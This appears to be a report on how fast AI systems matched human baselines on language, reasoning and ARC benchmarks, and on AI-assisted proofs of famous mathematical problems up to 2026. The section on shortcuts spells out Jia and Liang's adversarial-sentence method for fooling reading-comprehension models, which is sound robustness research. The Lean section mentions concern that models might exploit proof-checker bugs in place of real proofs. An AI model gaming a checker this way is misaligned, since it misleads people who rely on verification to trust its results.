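### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Early SQuAD programs learned to read mainly from the test's own 87,599 training questions. From 2018, researchers first trained a neural network to predict missing words or the next word in a much larger collection of ordinary text. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human-written answers. A network that predicts words well has to learn a good deal of grammar and many facts about the world.

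Researchers then fine-tuned the network, meaning they continued its training on labelled examples of one task. BERT, which Google published in October 2018, learned by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Others could download it and fine-tune it for almost any language test, so an improvement in pretraining raised scores on many tests at once.

Pretraining raised scores on both versions of SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang found that adding ELMo, a pretrained network that preceded BERT, raised one program's F1 score from 81.0 to 85.8 percent on SQuAD 1.1 and from 62.3 to 66.3 percent on SQuAD 2.0. On Stanford's leaderboard, the best F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 78.0 to 83.1 percent between 5 and 8 November 2018, when the first BERT systems appeared.

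OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, made fine-tuning less necessary because users could put a few solved examples before a new question instead of training the network further. GPT-3 scored 88.3 percent on the 273 Winograd sentences. The program that reached 90.1 percent was much smaller but had trained on tens of thousands of similar sentences.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, released in April 2018, averaged scores on nine language tasks. Most of the tasks came from existing collections. They included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether one statement follows from another. One task used Winograd schemas.

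*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) supplied the human baseline 13 months after GLUE's launch. Crowdworkers learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and averaged 87.1, a figure Nangia and Bowman called conservative because the workers had so little training. The best program at the time scored 83.9, up from 70.0 at launch. By early July XLNet, a pretrained network from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, had reached 88.4. A program had therefore passed the human baseline less than 15 months after GLUE's release and about six weeks after the baseline was published.

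SuperGLUE replaced GLUE in May 2019 with eight harder tasks and an average human score of 89.8. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the human scores for four tasks came from earlier papers, and SuperGLUE's creators measured the rest. *SuperGLUE* (2019) describes how they did this. Workers first completed a practice round of up to 30 examples, and those who scored at or above the median could continue. The human score was based on the majority vote of five workers.

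For at least one SuperGLUE task, the sample was only 100 items, which gives a standard error of three percentage points at a score near 90 percent. Google's T5 came within 0.9 points of the human average in October 2019. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed that average in January 2021 with a score of 90.3, 20 months after SuperGLUE's release. Contextual AI states that machines matched humans even faster on SuperGLUE than on GLUE, but this is true only if T5's score counts as a match.

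### HellaSwag and MMLU

HellaSwag, also from May 2019, requires a program to choose which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday activity. The descriptions come from video captions and how-to articles. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the test includes only those that fooled other programs but seemed absurd to people. Crowdworkers scored 95.6 percent, while the best program at release scored below 50 percent. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent after seeing ten examples in its prompt. If that counts as a match, HellaSwag lasted at most 46 months.

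"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" introduced the MMLU test in September 2020. It tests knowledge in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions that students collected from practice exams and other online sources. Crowdworkers scored 34.5 percent. The paper estimated that experts would score 89.8 percent, based partly on the scores of the top 5 percent of people who take the real exams.

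GPT-3 had already passed the crowdworkers' standard when MMLU came out, scoring 43.9 percent. The expert standard was met 39 months later, in December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 percent. It worked through each question 32 times and combined the results. With the usual prompt of five examples, it scored 83.7 percent, below GPT-4's 86.4 percent.

The table gives the waits. The expert baseline for MMLU is an estimate, and nobody sat the whole test to produce it.

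| Test | Released | Human baseline | First score to match or pass it | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 86.5 or 92.1% | 90.1%, November 2019 | about 100 |
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | June 2016 | 82.3% | 82.7%, January 2018 | 19 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | June 2016 | 91.2% | 91.7%, September 2018 | 27 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | 88.4, by July 2019 | under 15 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | June 2018 | 89.5% | 89.5%, March 2019 | 9 |
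| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | just over 90, January 2021 | 20 |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 95.6% | 95.3%, by March 2023 | at most 46 |
| MMLU, expert level | September 2020 | 89.8% | 90.0%, December 2023 | 39 |

Machines met the SQuAD 2.0, GLUE and Winograd schema challenges between March and November 2019, although the schemas were several times as old as the other two. This looks like a period effect, a change that makes all open challenges easier at the same time, whatever their age. GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 were met quickly in large part because they were released just before BERT. The three later tests lasted longer, partly because their makers chose tasks that pretrained programs still did poorly.

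### Did the programs use shortcuts?

A program can get a high score by exploiting patterns in the questions. If a SQuAD question asks "who", for instance, it can look for a person's name near words from the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this by adding a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph. They made the sentences in four steps:

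1. Change key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a false answer of a similar type, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that conflicts with the true answer.

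Jia and Liang tested 16 programs on 1,000 questions, trying up to five versions of the added sentence and keeping whichever lowered the score most. The programs' average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 percent. People's score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 percent, but much of that drop came from taking the worst of several attempts. With one randomly chosen sentence per question, people lost 3.4 points and the programs lost an average of 29. In a harsher test, adding strings of ten words, mostly gibberish, cut the average score of four programs to below 7 percent.

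The experiment is strong evidence that the programs of 2017 relied on matching words, but weaker evidence about later ones. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang noted that programs trained on similar distracting sentences were no longer easy to fool this way, although they may have just learned to ignore the last sentence. SQuAD 2.0 was a harder version of the same idea, because its false answers were already in the original paragraph. Programs still passed the human baseline within nine months, and by June 2021 the best F1 score was 93.2 percent.

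Something similar happened with the Winograd schemas. Trichelair and others had found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. WinoGrande, a larger test, then used an automatic filter to remove sentences with such clues. The best score on WinoGrande rose from 79.1 percent at release to 91.3 percent in 2021, against 94 percent for people. But Kocijan and colleagues point out that the filter left some easy associations in place. It also removed one sentence from many of the pairs, and pairing had protected the original test from simple rules.

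SQuAD 2.0 and WinoGrande came with thousands of training examples, from which a program could learn new shortcuts. GPT-4's result on HellaSwag is harder to explain that way because its prompt contained only ten examples, though its pretraining text may have included some of the questions. Shortcuts explain some of the early scores but are not a good explanation for the whole rise. Still, a program can score well on one kind of question without understanding language in general.

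These tests no longer help to compare the best models. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent on MMLU since 2024. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and AI companies have stopped publishing their MMLU scores.

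## Reasoning and expert-knowledge tests, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 François Chollet, a software engineer formerly at Google, has led the design of three puzzle tests, each meant to be easy for people and hard for the AI systems of its time. The first stood for five years, the second for eight to twenty months, depending on the standard used, and the third for about five months, in its makers' judgement. Other researchers responded to rising scores on tests such as MMLU by writing questions that only specialists could answer.

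### Questions for specialists

David Rein of New York University and his colleagues released GPQA in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had doctorates or were working towards them. Experts in the right field answered 65 percent correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would give 25 percent. GPQA stood for ten months, until OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 73 percent on a carefully checked subset of 198 questions in September 2024, compared with about 70 percent for experts OpenAI had recruited. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached about 94 percent on the same subset.

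The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Specialists in many subjects wrote its 2,500 questions. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, which partly explains why all the scores at release were under 10 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 44 percent in February 2026 without search or other tools. The organisers set no human baseline, and nobody is an expert in all the subjects, so no score clearly marks the point at which machines have met the challenge.

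### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which he later renamed ARC-AGI-1, in November 2019. Alongside it, he argued that skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain it with enough practice or data, as they had in Go. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Such a test needs tasks that are new to the system, come with very few examples, and require only knowledge that everyone has.

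Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first pair shows a black grid with a red cell at the top, then the same grid with the whole column below that cell turned red. In the second pair, a blue cell has a grey cell some way below it, and the blue spreads down only as far as the cell above the grey. The new grid has a green cell, a yellow cell and one grey cell under the green. Most people would see at once that colour spreads downwards until something blocks it.

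The rules rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects, contact and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers does not help much with new ones.

### ARC-AGI-1

The first competition, in 2020, offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted all the examples. Language models did much worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5 percent in 2024.

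In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a competition with more than $1 million in prizes. The grand prize required a score of 85 percent on hidden puzzles, with open-source code and a strict limit on computing power. Nobody won it, but the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during the contest (ARC Prize, 2024). Much of the gain came from test-time training, in which a program briefly trains its neural network on a puzzle's examples before answering.

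OpenAI's o3 passed 85 percent in December 2024. It is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two results on 100 puzzles that the foundation had kept off the internet. The model scored 75.7 percent with six attempts at each puzzle, at $26 per puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts, at $4,560 per puzzle. The foundation had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Chollet guessed that o3 searched among possible chains of reasoning, somewhat as a Go program searches among moves.

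Whether o3 had reached human level depends on which people it is compared with. With the smaller budget, it scored 82.8 percent on a public set of puzzles, well above the 64 percent that 1,729 crowdworkers averaged in one study. It did not match two early testers, who scored 97 and 98 percent on hidden puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a blog post that compares the baselines.

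The date is open to some question. The 87.5 percent result cost far more than the foundation's $10,000 limit for its public leaderboard. OpenAI had also trained the model on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version from the one tested. But later models showed clearly that machines could do the task, and by June 2026 ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 98.5 percent.

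### ARC-AGI-2

The second test came out on 24 March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but used rules with several interacting steps. Chollet had suggested three months earlier that o3 might score below 30 percent on it, while a smart person would score over 95 percent without training. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, at launch, reasoning models scored in the single digits and other language models scored zero.

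He was probably too optimistic about people. The foundation lists the human score as 100 percent, but this only means that at least two people solved each puzzle. According to the blog post's calculation from the foundation's own data, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle in the main test set solved it, which makes the average score 53 percent at most. The post suggests that some puzzles might have several equally good answers, or might simply be hard. The testers also had a reason to skip hard puzzles, since they earned $5 for each one they solved in a fixed time.

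Later machine scores support the second explanation. If half the puzzles had been ambiguous, even an ideal solver would have lost many points, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. That score also disproved the author's prediction that no system would ever exceed 95 percent.

Machines outscored the average human tester in December 2025. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other companies' models, reached 54 percent on 5 December, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. GPT-5.2 soon scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 per puzzle. By March 2026, the technology news site The Decoder considered the first and second tests effectively saturated. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2 percent in June.

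The open competition took longer because its programs had to run offline with little computing power. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the limit at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. In 2025 the winning team scored 24.03 percent, at 20 cents per puzzle. In results the foundation released on 4 December 2026, reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25 percent on the hidden puzzles, and three other teams also passed 85 percent. The offline record had risen 67 points in about a year, and machines could now do cheaply what o3 had done on the easier test for thousands of dollars per puzzle.

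Some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new ARC puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours exactly as ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that Gemini was trained on ARC data, but it does not show how much that raised its score.

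### ARC-AGI-3

The third test, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and use what they have learned on later, harder levels. The foundation published 25 of the games, uses 55 to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for the competition.

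Scores depend on how few actions a player needs. If the median person who finished a level took h actions and the AI took a, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. In a game's average, level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Suppose an AI matches the median person on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40 percent. If it took twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10 percent.

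The foundation announced the test by saying that humans score 100 percent, but again this does not describe a typical person. The foundation included a game if at least two of about ten members of the public finished it. The table of attempts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players finished one game, while only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48 percent. To score 100 percent, a machine must finish every level at least as efficiently as the median person who finished it, which is much better than the average tester did.

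When the test launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in early July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent two weeks later. At the start of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the software around the model, called the harness.

### The harness dispute

At launch, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure how a model copes with an unfamiliar task and a harness can contain much of the solution. To check this, it had researchers build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. A Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

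OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness handicapped the company's models by deleting their private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

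OpenAI turned on two settings available to all its customers. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Opus 5 had played the hidden games, which are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the hidden games with the standard harness.

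Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument, but he still ruled out harnesses that were designed for ARC or contained knowledge of its format. He said general settings available to every customer were fair as long as testers reported them and their cost.

Existing models had already scored much higher with a harness of the kind Chollet ruled out. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) described software that makes a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan new ones. Two Claude models scored 99 percent this way in July. The result does not count as solving the test, because developers can study the public games in advance, and the foundation had released a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues also used the second model to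 rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports two scores for the model, both from the hidden games. By then, the standard harness let a model carry forward notes it selected, and Astra scored 62.7 percent using it, at a cost of $26,000. The second harness, a provider adapter, used OpenAI's own methods for keeping reasoning and compacting long records. With it, Astra scored 99.9 percent for $19,000, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers less than $20 per game. Astra also wrote each game's rules in its own compact notation, much as Zeng and colleagues' harness had required earlier models to do.

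The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. The table gives them for the leading models in December 2026.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness affects both which model does best and when the challenge counts as solved. With the adapter, machines met the foundation's standard in September 2026, about five months after launch, and the foundation wrote that Astra "clears this bar". With the standard harness, the challenge was still open in December, so its waiting time is right-censored at eight months. The adapter is the better guide to whether machines can do the task, because the human testers could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under the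 same conditions.

The choice of harness matters much less if the goal is to match the average tester. Astra's 62.7 percent on the hidden games was already above OpenAI's 48 percent estimate for people on the easier public games, so the goal was met in September with either harness.

### Comparing the three waits

The next table measures each version against more than one standard. Waits are in months from release.

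| Test | Standard | Result that met it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average crowdworker, 64% | o3, December 2024 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 85%, any cost | o3, December 2024 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester, at most 53% | Poetiq, December 2025 | 8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 85%, any cost | Claude Fable 5, by June 2026 | at most 15 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 85%, offline competition | Chen and three other teams, December 2026 | 20 |
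| ARC-AGI-3 | Average tester, about 48% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Median efficiency on every level, adapter | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The same, standard harness | None by December 2026 | more than 8 |

The waits became much shorter, in large part because reasoning models arrived. ARC-AGI-1 lasted 61 months, but almost five years of that passed before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and the test lasted only three months afterward. The other two tests appeared when the method already existed. A test similar to ARC-AGI-1 released in early 2024 might have lasted less than a year.

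The effort put into ARC also grew. The prize money rose from $20,000 in 2020 to $2 million in 2026, and the number of teams rose from 913 to 8,466 across two competitions. Hardly any large laboratory reported ARC scores in 2020, but by 2026 the foundation was testing new models within days of their release. A problem is usually solved sooner when more people work on it, even if the methods improve no faster than before.

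The three waits are also not independent observations. Chollet's team had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022 and had started on ARC-AGI-3 by December 2024, in both cases before machines had mastered the previous version. But the team designed each version to be harder for machines than the last, and released it when scores on the old one were close to their ceiling. This guaranteed that scores would start low and that laboratories would be ready to work on the new version. Faster progress therefore leads to more new versions, and so to more short waits to count.

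However, knowing the weaknesses of the previous test should have helped the designers make the next one last longer. They checked their puzzles against current models, moved from still grids to interactive games, and made the hidden games unlike the public ones. Machines still met each new challenge sooner than the last. This is evidence of faster progress on tasks of this kind, but it is only weak evidence about challenges that need physical skill or years of work.

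In December 2024 Chollet wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether machines can come up with genuinely new ideas, a task few people would call easy.

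## Mathematics, from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2019 a group of researchers challenged AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and machines reached that standard about six years later. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and a mathematician working with an AI model proved it 167 years later. The longer wait isn't evidence that machines were slow, because Riemann was writing for mathematicians and no machine could have made a serious attempt for almost all of that time.

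### Challenges declared for machines

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) get six problems over two days, each worth seven points. The IMO Grand Challenge, declared in 2019, was to build a program that could win gold. To avoid arguments about marking, the organisers proposed that the program both receive the problems and write its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. They also wanted the program to be open source and public before the contest began.

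In July 2024, two Google DeepMind programs solved four of the olympiad's six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind became the first to solve five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limits. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, treats this result as the start of the rapid progress that followed. In July 2026, AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on that year's olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

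The 2025 systems did not meet the exact terms set in 2019, because they wrote their proofs in English rather than Lean and neither company released its program. But the challenge's organisers had chosen Lean to make the marking reliable, and the olympiad's own markers graded Google's answers. July 2025 is therefore a reasonable end date, which makes the wait about six years.

A less famous challenge, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 well-known theorems to formalise, took about 20 years to complete. Formalising a theorem means writing out its proof in enough detail for a computer to check it. People did most of this work themselves, using software. The last remaining theorem was Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. An Anthropic model formalised it in September 2026, according to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial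 College London. Buzzard had been working on his own version. The model followed a published account from 1995, so it had to fill in details but not discover the argument.

### Four problems posed for people

In 1946 Paul Erdős posed the **unit distance problem**, which asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, eventually staying below n^(1+ε) for any ε above zero. Most mathematicians believed him, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a simpler version, and within weeks others had improved the result.

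**The Jacobian conjecture.** In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed a conjecture about maps that move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. One example sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map (x − y², y) undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map will undo the original.

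On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Alpöge found it with Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to him, said that people could check the answer but that it would be nice "to be able to tell a story" about it.

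**The Navier-Stokes problem.** The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million, as one of its seven Millennium Prizes, for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the prize problem allows.

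People had already done some of the groundwork. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted results he and Alpöge had obtained for related equations, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). They had used AI heavily, but their approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explains that the approach adds smaller and smaller ripples to a flow. The larger motion amplifies each ripple until the ripple dominates the flow, just in time to amplify the next one. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method the pair were using, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup with no outside force, which is a stronger result.

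**The Riemann hypothesis.** The zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers for which the sum has no finite value. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from a known set of trivial cases, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. This limits how irregular the primes can be. For numbers up to a trillion, for example, it guarantees that the standard estimate of 37.6 billion primes is off by at most about 1.1 million.

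*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude produced the claimed proof between 6 October and 16 November 2026. Alpöge released it on 20 November. They started from a method that Stepanov had used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite fields. The method depends on polynomials that equal zero "several times over" at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating this property, and admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Claude's written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only about 17 million lines of Lean code.

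| Problem | Posed | Solved | Years | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 | Checked, simplified and improved the result afterwards |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July 2026 | 87 | Suggested the problem and worked with the model |
| Navier-Stokes | 2000, as a prize problem | September 2026 | 26 | Developed an approach to related equations; its role in OpenAI's proof is in dispute |
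| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 | Chose the approach and guided the model for six weeks |

In chess, Deep Blue's programmers could not help it choose a move during a game. Alpöge helped throughout the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the end date for that challenge marks the first solution by a person and a machine together. No machine has proved the hypothesis without an expert's guidance.

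### What Lean checks

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks each step. The kernel accepts B if the proof has established A and that A implies B, but not if the proof merely claims that B is obvious. Nobody therefore has to read 17 million lines to know that each one follows from the others.

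People do have to check what the code proves. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out four questions to ask about any proof in Lean, especially one written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them for the new proof within a day:

1. *Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean?* Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted a statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
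2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* A proof could quietly redefine a term and prove something easier. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. *Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?* Lean's own kernel and several checkers by other programmers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

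The fourth question had become more urgent during 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people began to worry a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the two proven checkers, had not seen any model do this unless someone asked it to.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check and reports, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on, and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version, which also passed. It is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length.

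Lean cannot check whether a written proof matches the code that comes with it. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarises a paper showing that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not match the written one, so the written argument needs separate checking. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it came with no written argument, but it is much harder to understand. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it the least digested of three results announced the same day.

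The Riemann hypothesis is solved if the standard is a correct proof, but not yet by the standard of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which also requires broad acceptance based on understanding before it awards a prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on 4 December 2026, called the verified proof a moment of enormous historic significance but said that the journey to human understanding would be arduous.

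### Time at risk

A problem's time at risk, meaning the years in which machines could make a serious attempt at it, is a better measure of how long it resisted them than its age is. The starting date is a matter of judgement, and the table shows several possible dates for the Riemann hypothesis.

| Clock starts at | Date | Years to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann's paper | 1859 | 167 |
| Machine proof of the Robbins problem | 1996 | 30 |
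| Gold-level olympiad score | July 2025 | 1.3 |
| Google's model solves four minor open problems | December 2025 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's model solves the unit distance problem | May 2026 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's model tries the Riemann hypothesis and fails | August 2026 | 0.3 |

The 1996 date is too early, because the program that solved the Robbins problem searched for consequences of a few short equations, and nothing suggests it could have handled the number theory in Alpöge's proof. July 2025 may also be too early, since olympiad problems have short solutions that talented teenagers can find in a few hours. In July 2026 Buzzard still thought AI could not write a delicate 150-page proof, because models tended to cover gaps in an argument with plausible filler.

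The August attempt supports the later dates. Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and the model failed but proved a new result on a related problem. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that it went through 650 unsuccessful ideas along the way. Anthropic did not expect the model's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. The hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Alpöge had his proof three months after the August attempt.

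There is a danger of circular reasoning here. If people decide that machines became able to solve a problem only shortly before they solved it, every time at risk will be short. The starting date should therefore depend on what machines had done on other problems. The olympiad result meets this condition and gives the longest of the plausible waits, at 16 months. Measured from the same date, the unit distance problem lasted 10 months, the Jacobian conjecture 12 and the Navier-Stokes problem almost 14. (The Jacobian figure is the most doubtful, because ordinary algebra software could test a candidate map decades ago, although it could not suggest promising ones.)

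The four problems ranged in age from 26 to 167 years, but all were solved within six months of each other. This is a much clearer period effect than the one in language tests in 2019. Improvement in AI models explains the timing far better than the problems' ages do.

### How many problems were tried

Machines solved all four of these problems, some with expert help. Counting only successes leaves out the many problems that machines tried and failed to solve, including other Millennium problems such as P versus NP.

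OpenAI's October 2026 release has the largest count of attempts. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that the resulting 722 manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9 percent of those tried. Other sources give different totals, probably because some count manuscripts and others count problems. Torres cites 377 results, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives 706.

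The model fully solved fewer than 9 percent of the problems, since the 372 include partial progress. Three of the manuscripts had a sign error, and OpenAI withdrew them. Of the theorems, 290 came with Lean code, but for about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Buzzard had no reason to expect the other proofs to fail, but in November many of them had not been fully tested.

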